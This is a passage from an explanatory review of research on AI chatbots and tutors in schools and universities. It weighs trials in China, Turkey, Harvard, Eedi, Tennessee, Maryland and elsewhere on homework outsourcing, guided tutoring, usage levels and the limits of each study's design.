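This method, *difference-in-differences*, removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one group always having been better at mathematics, and any change that affects both groups equally, such as a harder exam. It gives the effect of AI only if, without AI, the users' scores would have changed as much as the non-users' did.

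By this estimate, students' homework scores six to ten months after they started using AI were 18% higher than they would have been without it. They spent about 45 minutes on an assignment instead of 64. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. The exam losses were largest in social sciences, at 27%, and smallest in Chinese, at 9%.

National policy makes the entrance exams for senior high school and college far more important to students. Among students who had used AI for at least two years, the estimated losses were 24% on the senior high school exam and 18% on the college exam. Losses built up more slowly than on the monthly exams, perhaps because entrance exams also cover material students learned before they used AI.

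#### Who lost most

The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually quickly. Strömberg and colleagues classify AI users as outsourcing homework if they spend less than 50 minutes on an assignment, a pace that almost no student without AI matched. After more than five months of use, 81% of AI users met this definition. These students had high homework scores and very low exam scores, as one would expect if the AI was doing the work.

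AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on homework did about as well on exams as non-users who spent the same time. This could mean AI does no harm if students keep working, or that the students who kept working differed in other ways. Their earlier exam scores were close to average, so they don't seem to have been stronger students, but they may have had stricter parents or used the AI more carefully. Strömberg and colleagues caution against reading the link between homework time and exam scores as causal.

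Commentators still disagree about what this group shows. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay critical of AI in schools, objects to an article in The Economist that said AI can make studying more productive for those who use it intelligently. The essay points out that AI users who spent as long on their homework as non-users did not get better exam results. Very long homework times were also too rare among AI users to support any claim. Strömberg told the essay's author that only 20 AI users had ever spent 75 minutes on homework, and each did so in only one month.

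#### How far the design supports cause and effect

Several results support the claim that AI caused at least part of the loss. Before they started using AI, students scored almost the same on exams as those who never used it, and the two groups' scores rose and fell together. The loss also appeared on county-wide exams, so it can't have come from some teachers setting harder questions than others. Students who reported using AI for at most an hour a week lost about 5%, compared with 30% for those who reported five hours or more, but heavy users may have been less interested in school, which could explain part of that difference.

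The main threat is an event that both leads a student to start using AI and lowers her scores. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of parents who leave to work in another part of China. A child left behind might turn to AI for homework help and also do worse at school because of the separation. Matching scores before the event can't rule this out.

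Strömberg and colleagues answer that only five students who weren't using AI saw their scores fall by more than 20% over six months. If family upheavals often caused such falls, the falls should have been common among non-users too, especially in the first two years, when few students used AI. This is a strong argument that such events don't explain the whole loss. Demombynes points out that smaller shocks could still explain part of it, though he expects that part to be minor.

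The dates students gave for when they started using AI raise another doubt. Teachers told students to check when they had registered for AI tools, but the researchers couldn't verify that they did. Some students gave October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released and ten months before the launch of Doubao, which became one of the most popular tools in the county. The estimated loss for these early users was already about 25% in early 2023. Strömberg and colleagues argue that reporting too early a start date would only make the decline look slower. But if these students started later than they said, they had little chance to use AI before their scores fell, which makes a large early decline harder to attribute to it. Either they had unusually early access to a capable model or something else lowered their scores.

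The effect is also surprisingly large. Average monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 SD, which Demombynes calls extraordinarily large by the standards of education research. Part of the reason is that averages over seven to nine subjects vary less between students than single-subject scores do, so the same loss is larger in SD. In mathematics alone, the loss was 0.84 SD. That is still about four times the loss with GPT Base in Turkey, although the losses are similar in percentage terms (22% and 17%).

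The time saved on homework can't easily explain a loss this large. Students saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5% to 6% of their study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework is an especially valuable part of study and that the same students may also have used AI for other schoolwork. Both explanations are plausible, but they measured neither. The study is good evidence that doing homework with AI can reduce learning over months, but its estimate of the size of the effect needs confirmation elsewhere, preferably with dates taken from the AI companies' records.

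### When answers on request do harm

Differences in the tasks explain some of the conflict between these results. In the Turkish sessions and the fraction experiments, students practiced the kind of problem that was on the test, so a student who copied an answer missed the practice. At Middlebury, the tests covered facts and concepts, and writing the essay was only one way to learn them. A student who got help with a paragraph could spend more time reading about CRISPR.

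But AI doesn't always help with new material. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. A meta-analysis of studies in higher education, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference in effects between solving problems and acquiring knowledge, or between versions of the AI model. So the type of task alone can't predict the result.

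How students use the chatbot probably matters more. Contractor and Reyes use a simple economic model of a student who divides her effort between reading and writing. In their model, AI explanations make her reading more productive, so she learns more from the same effort. But if AI writes the essay, her own work no longer improves it, so she has less reason to read or write and can learn less. In Turkey and China, students also got better marks for practice or homework when they copied good answers, which rewarded them for doing less of the work.

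A fixed amount of study time may protect students from part of this loss. The Middlebury students could finish early, but on average those with AI worked as long as the others and used some of the time they saved on writing to read. The Chinese students could stop when the homework was done. A time limit is not enough on its own, since the Turkish students also practised in fixed sessions. If a student has more problems than she can finish, a limit may give her another reason to ask for answers.

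Supervision has a similar weakness. A teacher and another staff member were in every Turkish classroom to keep students off other websites, but GPT Base still gave them answers. Two supervisors watched each group at Middlebury, where most AI users asked for explanations anyway. For homework, Strömberg and colleagues suggest that parents and teachers watch how long students work instead of relying on marks. They add that more time may not help students who don't know how to learn with AI.

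None of these studies randomly varied time limits or supervision while keeping the task and the chatbot the same, so their effects remain guesses. The Turkish trial did randomly vary the chatbot's instructions, and students who had practised with GPT Tutor scored 2.8 points higher on the exam than those who had practised with GPT Base. But GPT Tutor was also far more accurate, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from withholding the answer.

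## Trials of tutors built to guide

In the Turkish trial, GPT Tutor avoided the loss that GPT Base caused, but students learned no more from it than from their textbooks. Tutors built to guide students have done better in several other trials. Those trials compared them with very different alternatives, including a physics class, human tutors, written hints and an hour of unrelated videos, so a good result doesn't always mean that the guidance helped.

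### In place of a physics class

In autumn 2023, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues tested a guided tutor on 194 students in Kestin's introductory physics course at Harvard. The Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reported the preliminary results, and the team's paper, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, came out in 2025. The trial covered two lessons in consecutive weeks, on surface tension and fluid flow. One group attended the first lesson in class and learned the second from the tutor at home, while the other group did the reverse. Each student learned both ways, so most differences between students don't affect the comparison.

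Students averaged 4.4 points on the test after a lesson with the tutor and 3.6 after a class. The Harvard Gazette reported that they learned about twice as much with the tutor, based on how much their scores rose from a test before the lesson. That implies a starting average of about 2.8, and gains of about 1.6 points with the tutor and 0.8 in class.

The tutor ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models and had the correct solutions. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, its instructions were to keep replies to a few sentences, reveal only one step at a time and encourage students to try before it gave the answer. It used the same activities as the class and drew on the feedback notes Kestin had planned to use in class.

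The class was a demanding comparison because Kestin has students work on problems together before he explains anything. But the tutor also let students go at their own pace and gave each of them individual feedback, and the researchers think these advantages explain the result. An ordinary chatbot with the same activities would also have offered both, but no group used one, so the trial can't show whether holding back steps helped.

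Students took the test right after each lesson. The researchers supervised the home sessions over Zoom, and students might not have finished them without supervision. Kestin told KQED that in early tests with homework, the tutor seemed to help with basic problems but not advanced ones. He would use it to introduce a topic before class.

### In place of a human tutor

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a seven-week trial in 2025 of three kinds of help for 165 students aged 13 to 15. The trial ran on Eedi, a British mathematics platform that gives students short units of multiple-choice questions and offers help when they get the first question wrong. Eedi and the Google team that trained LearnLM randomly assigned 91 students to get written hints, each prepared in advance for a particular wrong answer, and the other 74 to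 chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them. A human tutor checked every draft and could edit or replace it before the student saw it.

| Students who answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, straight after the help | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
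| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because students answered that question before getting any help with it. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 points (95% interval −1.4 to 12.4), and the researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. Its 10-point advantage over written hints was much more certain. But the measure is a single multiple-choice question, which students usually reached soon after getting help with an earlier one.

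The same student could get a human tutor for one mistake and LearnLM for the next. This allowed a fair comparison with few students, but it meant the researchers couldn't measure the effect of spending weeks with one kind of tutor. Some of the human tutors said they had picked up better questions from LearnLM's drafts. If they used those questions in their own chats, the trial may have understated LearnLM's advantage.

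#### Why tutors changed the messages

Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The typical edit changed a few words, though about 8% of edits changed only one or two characters, nearly always to remove or replace an emoji. A later check found five factual errors and nothing harmful. Pacing was the most common reason for an edit, accounting for 44% of the 926 changes. LearnLM's instructions told it to guide students by asking questions, and it often kept asking after a student had run out of patience. One tutor said that "quite often the students just got frustrated" and then lost all interest in the question. Another said that when a student had found the answer, LearnLM would ask for an explanation, and the student would want to leave.

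Another fifth of the edits changed the tone. For instance, tutors greeted students they had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier chats.

By these figures, human tutors adjusted the pacing of about one draft in nine, so the trial did not test the model on its own. Unsupervised, the model might have done worse, because the human tutors removed the questions most likely to make a student give up. Such questions seem to have led some students to give up on the chemistry tutor, which had no human to step in.

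#### A second trial with a standardized test

Eedi and Google DeepMind have since run a larger trial. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the trial's public registration, planned for 1,200 students in ten schools, each of whom would get one kind of help throughout. The four kinds are:

- Eedi's usual explanations and practice
- a human tutor
- an AI tutor that knows the question, the student's answer and the likely misconception
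- the same AI tutor with the student's past results and misconceptions as well

The main outcome is the score on STAR Maths, a standardized test that Eedi didn't write. In *Launched*, Eedi reported a final total of 1,525 students and promised results for summer 2026.

With the planned 1,200 students, the trial had a 99% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between the two AI groups, but only a 59% chance of detecting 0.1 SD. It could easily miss a small improvement that would be worth having across a school system. Human tutors again check every message, so the trial tests supervised AI tutoring.

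#### AI tutors without supervision

In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), the AI tutors worked alone. In summer 2026, 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, took two tests of new questions modelled on the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. After the first, a mathematical or verbal test of 27 questions, they reviewed their mistakes for five minutes. They then spent an hour being tutored by one of 13 language models or by a human on a video call, or watching educational videos on unrelated subjects. They took the second test, with different questions, immediately afterwards.

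Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched videos (interval 4.1 to 8.2), a difference of between one and a half and two questions. They improved by 0.6 points less than students with a human tutor, but chance could easily explain that difference.

Northcutt and colleagues conclude that AI and human tutoring were equivalent, meaning that the data rule out a difference of more than 0.25 SD, or 4.1 points, in either direction. This limit is generous, since human tutoring beat the videos by only about 6.7 points. An AI tutor could have lost more than half of that benefit and still counted as equivalent. But the 90% interval for the difference, −2.2 to 1.0 points, is well inside the limit, so AI tutoring probably delivered at least two-thirds of the benefit of human tutoring. When the researchers analysed the two tests separately, they could establish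 equivalence for mathematics but not for the verbal test.

The trial had no group that spent the hour solving GRE problems without a tutor. The AI tutors gave students practice problems as well as explanations, and practice alone might have produced much of the 6.2 points. Students also took the test immediately, so the trial didn't measure how much they would have remembered a week later.

#### Good teaching and good results

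Northcutt and colleagues also scored the models on their teaching. Experts compared the lesson plans and practice problems, and a program searched the conversations for six behaviours, such as asking students to explain their reasoning or letting them attempt a problem before showing a solution. Some models with poor scores still produced gains as large as those from human tutors.

Reply speed is one possible explanation. The fastest model, GPT-5.4 mini, took about 2 seconds to reply, and the slowest, GPT-5.5 Pro, took 31. In mathematics, students with faster tutors sent more messages, students who sent more messages solved more practice problems correctly, and those who solved more improved more. None of these links was significant for the verbal test. Students who are learning well may also send more messages and solve more problems, whatever the tutor does.

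The behaviour score is a weak measure too. A model got full credit if it asked for an explanation once in an hour, and models that wrote more had more chances to score. So the result doesn't show that these behaviours are useless, but it does give designers reason to be careful about choosing a model by how much its replies resemble good teaching. Price was no more useful for choosing a model. Gemma 4 31B, which cost about 7 cents a session, was one of six models that individually passed the test of equivalence with human tutors, although testing so many models makes it more likely that at least one passed by chance.

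Some comparisons have favoured human tutors over AI. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* describes AI mathematics teaching as fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reported that one of the AI tools struggled to give high-quality feedback.

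### The same exercises with and without AI

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested what an AI tutor adds to practice software. The trial took place in March 2026 with more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 around Chattanooga, Tennessee. Students spent one class period using NUMI, a platform the researchers built with short videos, practice questions and worked solutions.

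Half of the students also had an AI tutor. Before an attempt, they could sometimes click "Help me get started" and get a question with two possible answers. For 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5, the question might be whether the 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket or only the x. After a student's first mistake, the tutor automatically took her through the solution step by step, while students without AI just saw the worked solution. On average, students with both the tutor and the mastery rule went through about two walkthroughs and clicked the button twice.

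The researchers thought students might need a reason to use the help well, so they also randomly assigned half of each group to a mastery rule. These students had to watch at least a minute of the video and answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, so a student who got through one question without understanding it would soon get stuck.

#### What the mastery rule did alone

Without AI, the rule led students to attempt 4.6 more questions in the first exercise, but they got only 1.2 more right, so about three-quarters of the extra attempts were wrong. The share of students who reached three correct answers in a row rose by 29 percentage points. On an unaided test a week later, students who had practiced under the rule did no better than those who had not.

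Three correct answers in a row can come from understanding, luck, or imitating the solution to a nearly identical question a minute earlier. Oreopoulos and colleagues couldn't tell how often each happened. The result means that designers can't take a rising count of "mastered" skills as evidence that students will remember them.

#### What the AI added

The AI slowed students down. Without the mastery rule, students with AI completed about one question fewer in the first exercise and spent 1.6 minutes longer on it. With the rule, the AI's effect was clearest after a mistake. Students with AI were then 8.5 percentage points more likely to get their next question right and needed about one attempt fewer to reach a correct answer, but they took 2.9 minutes longer to do so. The AI also affected which students made mistakes, so these comparisons are less reliable than one between the full groups.

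Each student had practised one of two topics, and the test a week later covered both, so the topic a student hadn't practised showed how she would have done without the session. Among students with the mastery rule, 40.2% of those with AI and 37.0% of those without it correctly answered the practised question from the first exercise. The two groups did almost equally well on the matching unpractised question, which suggests that the AI group wasn't simply better at mathematics.

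The gain of 3.1 points (the percentages are rounded) was not quite statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.065. It comes from one of four questions, and the comparison across both exercises was too imprecise to show an effect. Without the mastery rule, the AI made no clear difference to the delayed test. Still, practice without AI or the mastery rule raised scores on the same kind of question by only 4.3 points, so an extra 3 would be useful if the effect is real.

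NUMI was probably not an entirely fair test of the AI, because the website was slow in some early sessions and the AI group had to exchange more messages with it. The extra time matters in any classroom, though. Students who spent longer on the first exercise had less time for the second, so the researchers couldn't tell how the AI affected learning from the second exercise. They suggest the tutor could give shorter explanations, or step in only when a student is likely to be stuck.

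### The same tutor with different problems

A tutor can also make practice harder or easier by choosing the next problem. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same lectures and the same GPT-4o-based tutor, instructed not to give direct answers. One group got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while a program chose the difficulty of each problem for the other group.

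#### How the program chose

The program describes a student by how many serious attempts she needs to solve a standard problem. Suppose she needs 6 at the start of a module, and would need 2 after as much practice as could help her. She then has a gap of 4 attempts to close. After each problem, the program assumes that the gap has shrunk:

gap after = gap before × e^(−s × (1.2 + d))

Here s is how fast the student learns, and d is the difficulty of the problem: 0 for easy, 1 for medium, 2 for hard and 3 for very hard. The formula assumes that harder problems teach more. The program aims to give an easy problem while more than 60% of the original gap remains, a medium one from 60% down, a hard one from 40% and a very hard one from 20%. For a slow learner with s = 0.2 and a fast one with s = 0.5, the targets would be:

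| Problem | Slow learner: gap left | Slow learner: next problem | Fast learner: gap left | Fast learner: next problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Easy | 100% | Easy |
| 2 | 79% | Easy | 55% | Medium |
| 3 | 62% | Easy | 18% | Very hard |
| 4 | 49% | Medium | 2% | Very hard |
| 5 | 31% | Hard | 0% | Very hard |
| 6 | 17% | Very hard | 0% | Very hard |

The program estimates how fast a student learns from data such as her earlier modules and her chats with the tutor, then revises the estimate after every problem. On the first easy problem, the model predicts that the slow learner will need about 4.6 attempts on average and the fast one about 3.8. If the program had started with equal probabilities for both and the student needed only 2 attempts, the probability that she is a fast learner would rise from 50% to 61%. To choose a problem, the program simulates the next ten for each possible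 difficulty and picks the difficulty that should keep her closest to her targets.

Judging students by whether their answers are right, as older software usually did, works badly in programming, where a missing bracket can make a good first attempt fail and students keep trying until the code runs. Chung and colleagues therefore had a language model count only the attempts that changed how the code worked, ignoring typo fixes and formatting changes. This count explained 14% of the variation in students' results, compared with 8% for a count of all attempts.

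#### What the changed order achieved

The course ended with a written exam, taken without devices. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the adapted order scored 0.15 SD higher. Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while those with Python experience gained almost nothing. Chung and colleagues equate 0.15 SD with up to six to nine months of schooling, but that comparison uses yearly progress on broad tests, and an exam on a single course usually shows larger effects. The students were also volunteers, as The Hechinger Report noted, and could earn a certificate to use in college applications.

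Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the group with the adapted order made more attempts at them and spent more time on them. In a statistical analysis, this extra effort accounted for nearly all the gain. That fits productive struggle, though the researchers didn't assign effort at random, and students who were learning more may have been more willing to keep working.

The adapted order also gave students harder problems on average. In simulations using pilot data, the program's choices averaged 2.7 on the 0-to-3 difficulty scale, compared with 0.8 for a fixed order. The fixed order may have been too easy, and a harder one might have worked as well for everybody. Chung and colleagues reply that in the pilot, which assigned difficulty at random, harder problems helped only students who already knew some Python. That analysis had 28 students, too few to settle the question.

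It is also unclear how much the language model contributed to choosing problems. In the simulations, leaving out the model's information about students' earlier work and chats lowered the program's score for matching difficulty to the student only from 0.942 to 0.935, so a simpler program might have produced much of the same gain.

### Which features the trials isolate

Two groups can differ in one respect that the researchers chose and in several others that came with it:

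| Trial | What the researchers varied | What changed along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics | AI tutor or class | Pace, individual feedback, working alone |
| First Eedi trial | Who wrote the messages | Human editing of the AI's drafts |
| StudentBench | AI tutor, human tutor or videos | Practice problems, and text or video calls |
| NUMI | AI tutor or worked solutions | Hints before attempts, walkthroughs after mistakes, time per question |
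| NUMI | Mastery rule or free progress | Required video, amount of practice |
| Taipei | Adapted or fixed order | Average difficulty |

The NUMI and Taipei trials come closest to testing a single design choice. They suggest that an AI tutor's value depends partly on the exercises that accompany it. In the Taipei trial, the same tutor helped students more when a program chose their problems. NUMI's result is consistent with this, but the evidence that its tutor worked better with the mastery rule is weak.

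None of these trials compared a tutor that withholds answers with an otherwise identical one that gives them. The closest was in Taipei, where Chung and colleagues also randomly varied the tutor's teaching instructions and found no significant differences in exam scores or engagement. But all the versions refused to give direct answers, so this shows only that other differences in style didn't matter much there. The earlier trial by Cao and colleagues did compare hints with answers but had no delayed test.

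One of the trials planned for England in 2027 will compare AI that guides students with AI that answers their questions, after students have had time to forget. *EEF launches three landmark studies*, from the Education Endowment Foundation, describes the design. Students aged 14 and 15 will revise science with the guided mode of Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini, with the standard mode, or without AI, and will take an unaided test one or two weeks later. The guided modes do more than withhold answers, so even this trial will not isolate the effect of withholding them.

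## Trials over a whole term or year

Most of the trials described so far lasted between an hour and a few weeks, and someone usually made sure students used the tool. Over a whole term, students can ignore an AI tutor or let it replace other parts of the course. Until recently, schools had little evidence about the effects of using one for that long. By October 2025, the AI Hub for Education had found no strong causal study of an AI tool for students in American schools.

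Several long trials have since reported results that seem to conflict. Scores rose slightly in Tennessee middle schools that used Khanmigo, grades fell in University of Maryland courses with an AI assistant, and exam scores rose at 19 universities where instructors designed their own AI tools. In two trials of a reading platform, many children never used it.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, which includes Chattanooga. These schools already gave weaker students a daily small-group mathematics session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises, with Khanmigo one click away. The other grades kept their existing sessions, usually a mixture of teaching, worksheets and practice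 software that had no chatbot. Attendance was 94% in both groups, so Khan Academy replaced other practice instead of adding to it.

Students took MAP, a standardized test, every term. The programme raised scores by 0.02 SD in the first year, indistinguishable from zero, and by 0.08 SD in the second. The average over both years was 0.06 SD a year, just short of statistical significance. An analysis by term, which used more of the data, found a borderline significant gain of 1.3 national percentile ranks per term. The programme cost only about $15 per student a year.

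Students left the remedial sessions once they had caught up, and by the last term 40% of those in the analysis had left. Oreopoulos and Low still counted them. If the programme helped more students catch up and leave, excluding them would have removed the students it had helped most. But including them lowers the average effect, because they no longer used the programme. The estimated effect of taking part for the whole second year is about 0.14 SD, or less if students kept some of the benefit after they left.

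MAP scores also determined which Khan Academy exercises each student got, so the practice may have matched this test unusually closely. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from Tennessee's state test, which was not used to assign exercises.

#### Practice or conversation?

The trial compared a whole programme with the usual sessions, so it can't isolate what Khanmigo contributed. The best guide is an earlier study by Taryn Eames and colleagues, who used the same test to estimate the effect of Khan Academy without AI. Each hour of practice raised scores by 0.0047 SD on average, and by 0.0086 SD in the classes that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. Students in the Tennessee programme practised for 10.8 hours in the second year. Without AI, one would therefore expect a gain somewhere between these two figures:

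10.8 × 0.0047 = 0.05 SD

10.8 × 0.0086 = 0.09 SD

The actual gain of 0.08 SD is within this range, so the exercises alone could explain it. The comparison is rough because Eames and colleagues did not assign practice at random. They also found smaller gains per hour among weaker students, so a gain near the top of the range is better than one would expect for a remedial class. The tutor may have helped a little, or the supervised sessions may have made the practice more efficient.

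Oreopoulos and Low found that students who mastered more skills each week improved more on the test. Once they controlled for skills mastered, students who chatted more with Khanmigo did not improve more than others. This is weaker evidence against the tutor than it looks, because if a conversation helped a student master a skill, they would have counted the resulting gain as an effect of mastering the skill and not of the conversation.

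#### What students wrote to the tutor

Records from 563 students in the second year show how they used Khanmigo. Of these students, 96% sent it at least one message. But the median student wrote to it on a third of the days she practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. When students did write after a mistake, the conversations were short, with a median of three student messages. The table shows what all the messages contained:

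| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answer to Khanmigo's question, without explanation | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt, such as a request for help | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a yes or no, or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Short answers don't necessarily show a lack of effort. If Khanmigo asked the algebra student what the 3 multiplies and she typed "x and 4", she would have done what the tutor wanted, but her message would still belong in the first row. Students seldom asked about something that puzzled them, though. One asked for the answer, saying there was no point in redoing an exercise they had already got wrong.

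Khanmigo's refusal to give answers may have put some students off, but the trial can't show whether it did because no group had a version that gave answers. The extra click needed to open the chat was probably not the main obstacle, because students did not write to Khanmigo noticeably more often when Khan Academy made the chat open by default in January 2026.

### A course assistant at Maryland

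The University of Maryland added a GPT-4o-based assistant to the website where students find course materials and hand in work. It searched materials selected by the instructor to answer students' questions. By default it answered directly, but instructors could switch it to a tutor mode that guided students towards an answer.

The university wanted to test the assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. Barshay reports that in autumn 2025, researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add it to their courses, while the other 15 taught without it. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, analyses the results for 2,379 students.

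When different instructors taught sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in the sections with the assistant. In the full sample, which also included comparisons between similar courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, a difference that was not significant by the usual standard. In the same-course comparisons, students with the assistant also viewed fewer pages on the course website (−0.37 SD), were active there on fewer days (−0.51 SD) and participated less in recorded activities such as discussions, assignments and quizzes (−0.90 SD). The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to attend college.

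About 74% of students' requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and 11% were for practice or help preparing for a test. Only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

#### Large losses from a tool few students used

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that the paper's abstract omits its most important finding, that hardly anyone used the assistant. Only about 15% of the students who had access tried it, and about 40% of those had a single session. Most of the use was in one or two science and technology courses, around exam dates. Bartanen also objects to calling the intervention tutoring, because only two instructors had the tutor mode on at the end of the term. The October version of the paper was called *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*,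 while the newer title refers to "access to" a tutor.

A simple calculation shows how serious the problem of low use is. Suppose the assistant could affect only the students who used it. An average loss of 0.37 SD among everyone with access would then require this loss among the users:

0.37 / 0.15 = 2.5 SD

That would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. The same calculation for recorded participation gives 6 SD, which is not believable. Even if users were somewhat more common in the matched sections, the assistant's effect on its users alone can't explain losses this large. Either it affected students who never opened it, or something else lowered the grades.

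Bartanen expected an effect near zero with so little use, and considers the reported losses implausible enough to dismiss. In a passage Bartanen quotes, the Maryland researchers reply that one has to consider "the broader AI environment" at the university and in society. For example, an assistant on the official course page might have made students feel freer to use ChatGPT for their coursework. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reported in October that the university was still holding off on a wider release.

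### Tools designed by instructors

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested a less uniform approach, in which each instructor had to propose an AI tool suited to the class before the random assignment. Allowing students to use ChatGPT for homework did not meet this requirement. The trial ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026 with 42 instructors and 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics, data analysis and operations.

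The researchers then randomly chose which classes would get their tool at once and which would wait at least a term. Instructors in both groups had technical support and advice on design. The instructors who waited also wanted to use AI and had a plan for it, so enthusiasm alone can't easily explain the result.

In 19 classes, instructors built coaches that questioned students, and in 18 they built tutors for practice, feedback and exam preparation. Others had students interview simulated customers or managers, or run interactive simulations. In 25 classes, a tool helped students find their way around the course. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they saw an answer.

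The researchers measured learning with supervised, in-person exams taken without AI. They used difference-in-differences, with the same instructor's earlier classes as the baseline. The tools raised scores by 0.32 SD (interval 0.06 to 0.59). When each class counted equally, the effect was 0.26 SD.

The researchers detected no change in course evaluations or in engagement, which they measured with whatever records each class had, such as attendance or homework completion. But in an anonymous survey that about 41% of students answered, 16 times as many said the AI had improved their experience of the course as said it had made it worse.

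#### Which classes counted

The main analysis of learning covered 44 of the 67 times that a class ran during the trial. The researchers excluded ten because the instructor, curriculum or assessment had changed, two because the instructor had not properly introduced the tool, and one because of a mistake in the random assignment. They excluded another ten because students could have used AI in the exam.

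That last exclusion makes sense, but the researchers had not planned it in advance, and any exclusion after random assignment can make the groups less alike. The results were similar in other analyses, including ones that kept the two classes where the tool had not been properly introduced.

The exams are another reason for caution. Instructors chose them as the outcome measure before they knew which group they were in, but they knew their group while teaching. A tutor that offers exam practice may also prepare students closely for one instructor's questions, so the effect could be smaller on an outside test. Effects are usually smaller on outside tests than on tests that researchers write themselves.

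Li and colleagues believe the tools worked because instructors designed them for their own students. The trial didn't test this, because no class got a standard tool for comparison. The researchers also had too few classes to tell which kinds of tool worked best. A role-play or a set of extra practice questions might also have helped without AI.

### Children who never opened the reading tutor

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI platform that gives young children individual reading instruction and feedback. One trial involved 174 children in after-school programmes, and the other involved 181 children in school. The plan was for children to have at least two half-hour sessions a week for 14 to 31 weeks. The provider says children usually begin to benefit at about 30 minutes a week.

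The researchers randomly assigned some children to use the platform alone and others to use it in a small group with a human helper. The helpers were programme staff in one trial and middle-school students in the other. They asked the children how they were doing, encouraged them and fixed technical problems, but did not teach reading. These activities left about 15 minutes of each session for the platform.

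| | After-school trial | In-school trial |
|---|---|---|
| Children working alone who ever used the platform | 61% | 53% |
| Minutes a week, working alone | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra minutes a week with a helper | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Stories a week, working alone | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Extra stories a week with a helper | 0.2 | 0.9 |

At 5 minutes a week, a child would take about six weeks to do what the provider recommends for one week. The children who used the platform also tended to be stronger students already and were less likely to receive special education services.

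Helpers got children to read 70% to 80% more stories, even though the helpers spent half the session on other things. But this added only 22 minutes of practice over the after-school trial and 98 minutes over the in-school one, and reading scores did not improve. Because every child had access to the platform, the trials can't show whether using it teaches children to read.

### Why the results differ

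The literacy trials compared two ways of using an AI tutor. The other three compared AI tools with courses or sessions that had none, but they differed in what the researchers assigned and how they measured learning:

| Trial | Randomly assigned | Outcome | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | 53 grades in 18 schools | Standardized test | 0.06 SD a year |
| Maryland | 30 instructors | Course grade | −0.29 SD |
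| 19 universities | 55 classes | Supervised exam | 0.32 SD |

#### How much students used the tools

Low use is a good explanation for the lack of gains in the literacy trials and for why Khanmigo seems to have added little to the exercises. But it makes the Maryland result harder to explain, because a tool that few students open should have little effect, positive or negative.

It is unclear whether students at the 19 universities used their tools much more. About half the instructors described use as uneven, and one said "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once". If only half the students used the tools and the others gained nothing, the effect on users would have to be about 0.64 SD, more than twice the average effect of human tutoring in schools. So either most students used them, or the true average effect is towards the lower end of the interval.

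Students seem to use a tutor more when someone sets them work that involves it. With Goblins, a mathematics website used in Arizona, teachers chose the problems, and Barshay reports that half of the 6,000 students solved at least two a week. In the NUMI trial, in the same district as the Khanmigo trial, Oreopoulos and colleagues had the tutor step in after a student's first mistake, without waiting for a request for help. In the Khanmigo trial in Tennessee, students had to practise during the sessions but didn't have to talk to Khanmigo.

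#### What the tools were for

The Maryland assistant mainly answered questions, while many of the tools at the 19 universities gave students problems to solve or decisions to make. This difference could explain why the Maryland assistant did not help, since students in shorter trials often learned little from a chatbot that did the work for them.

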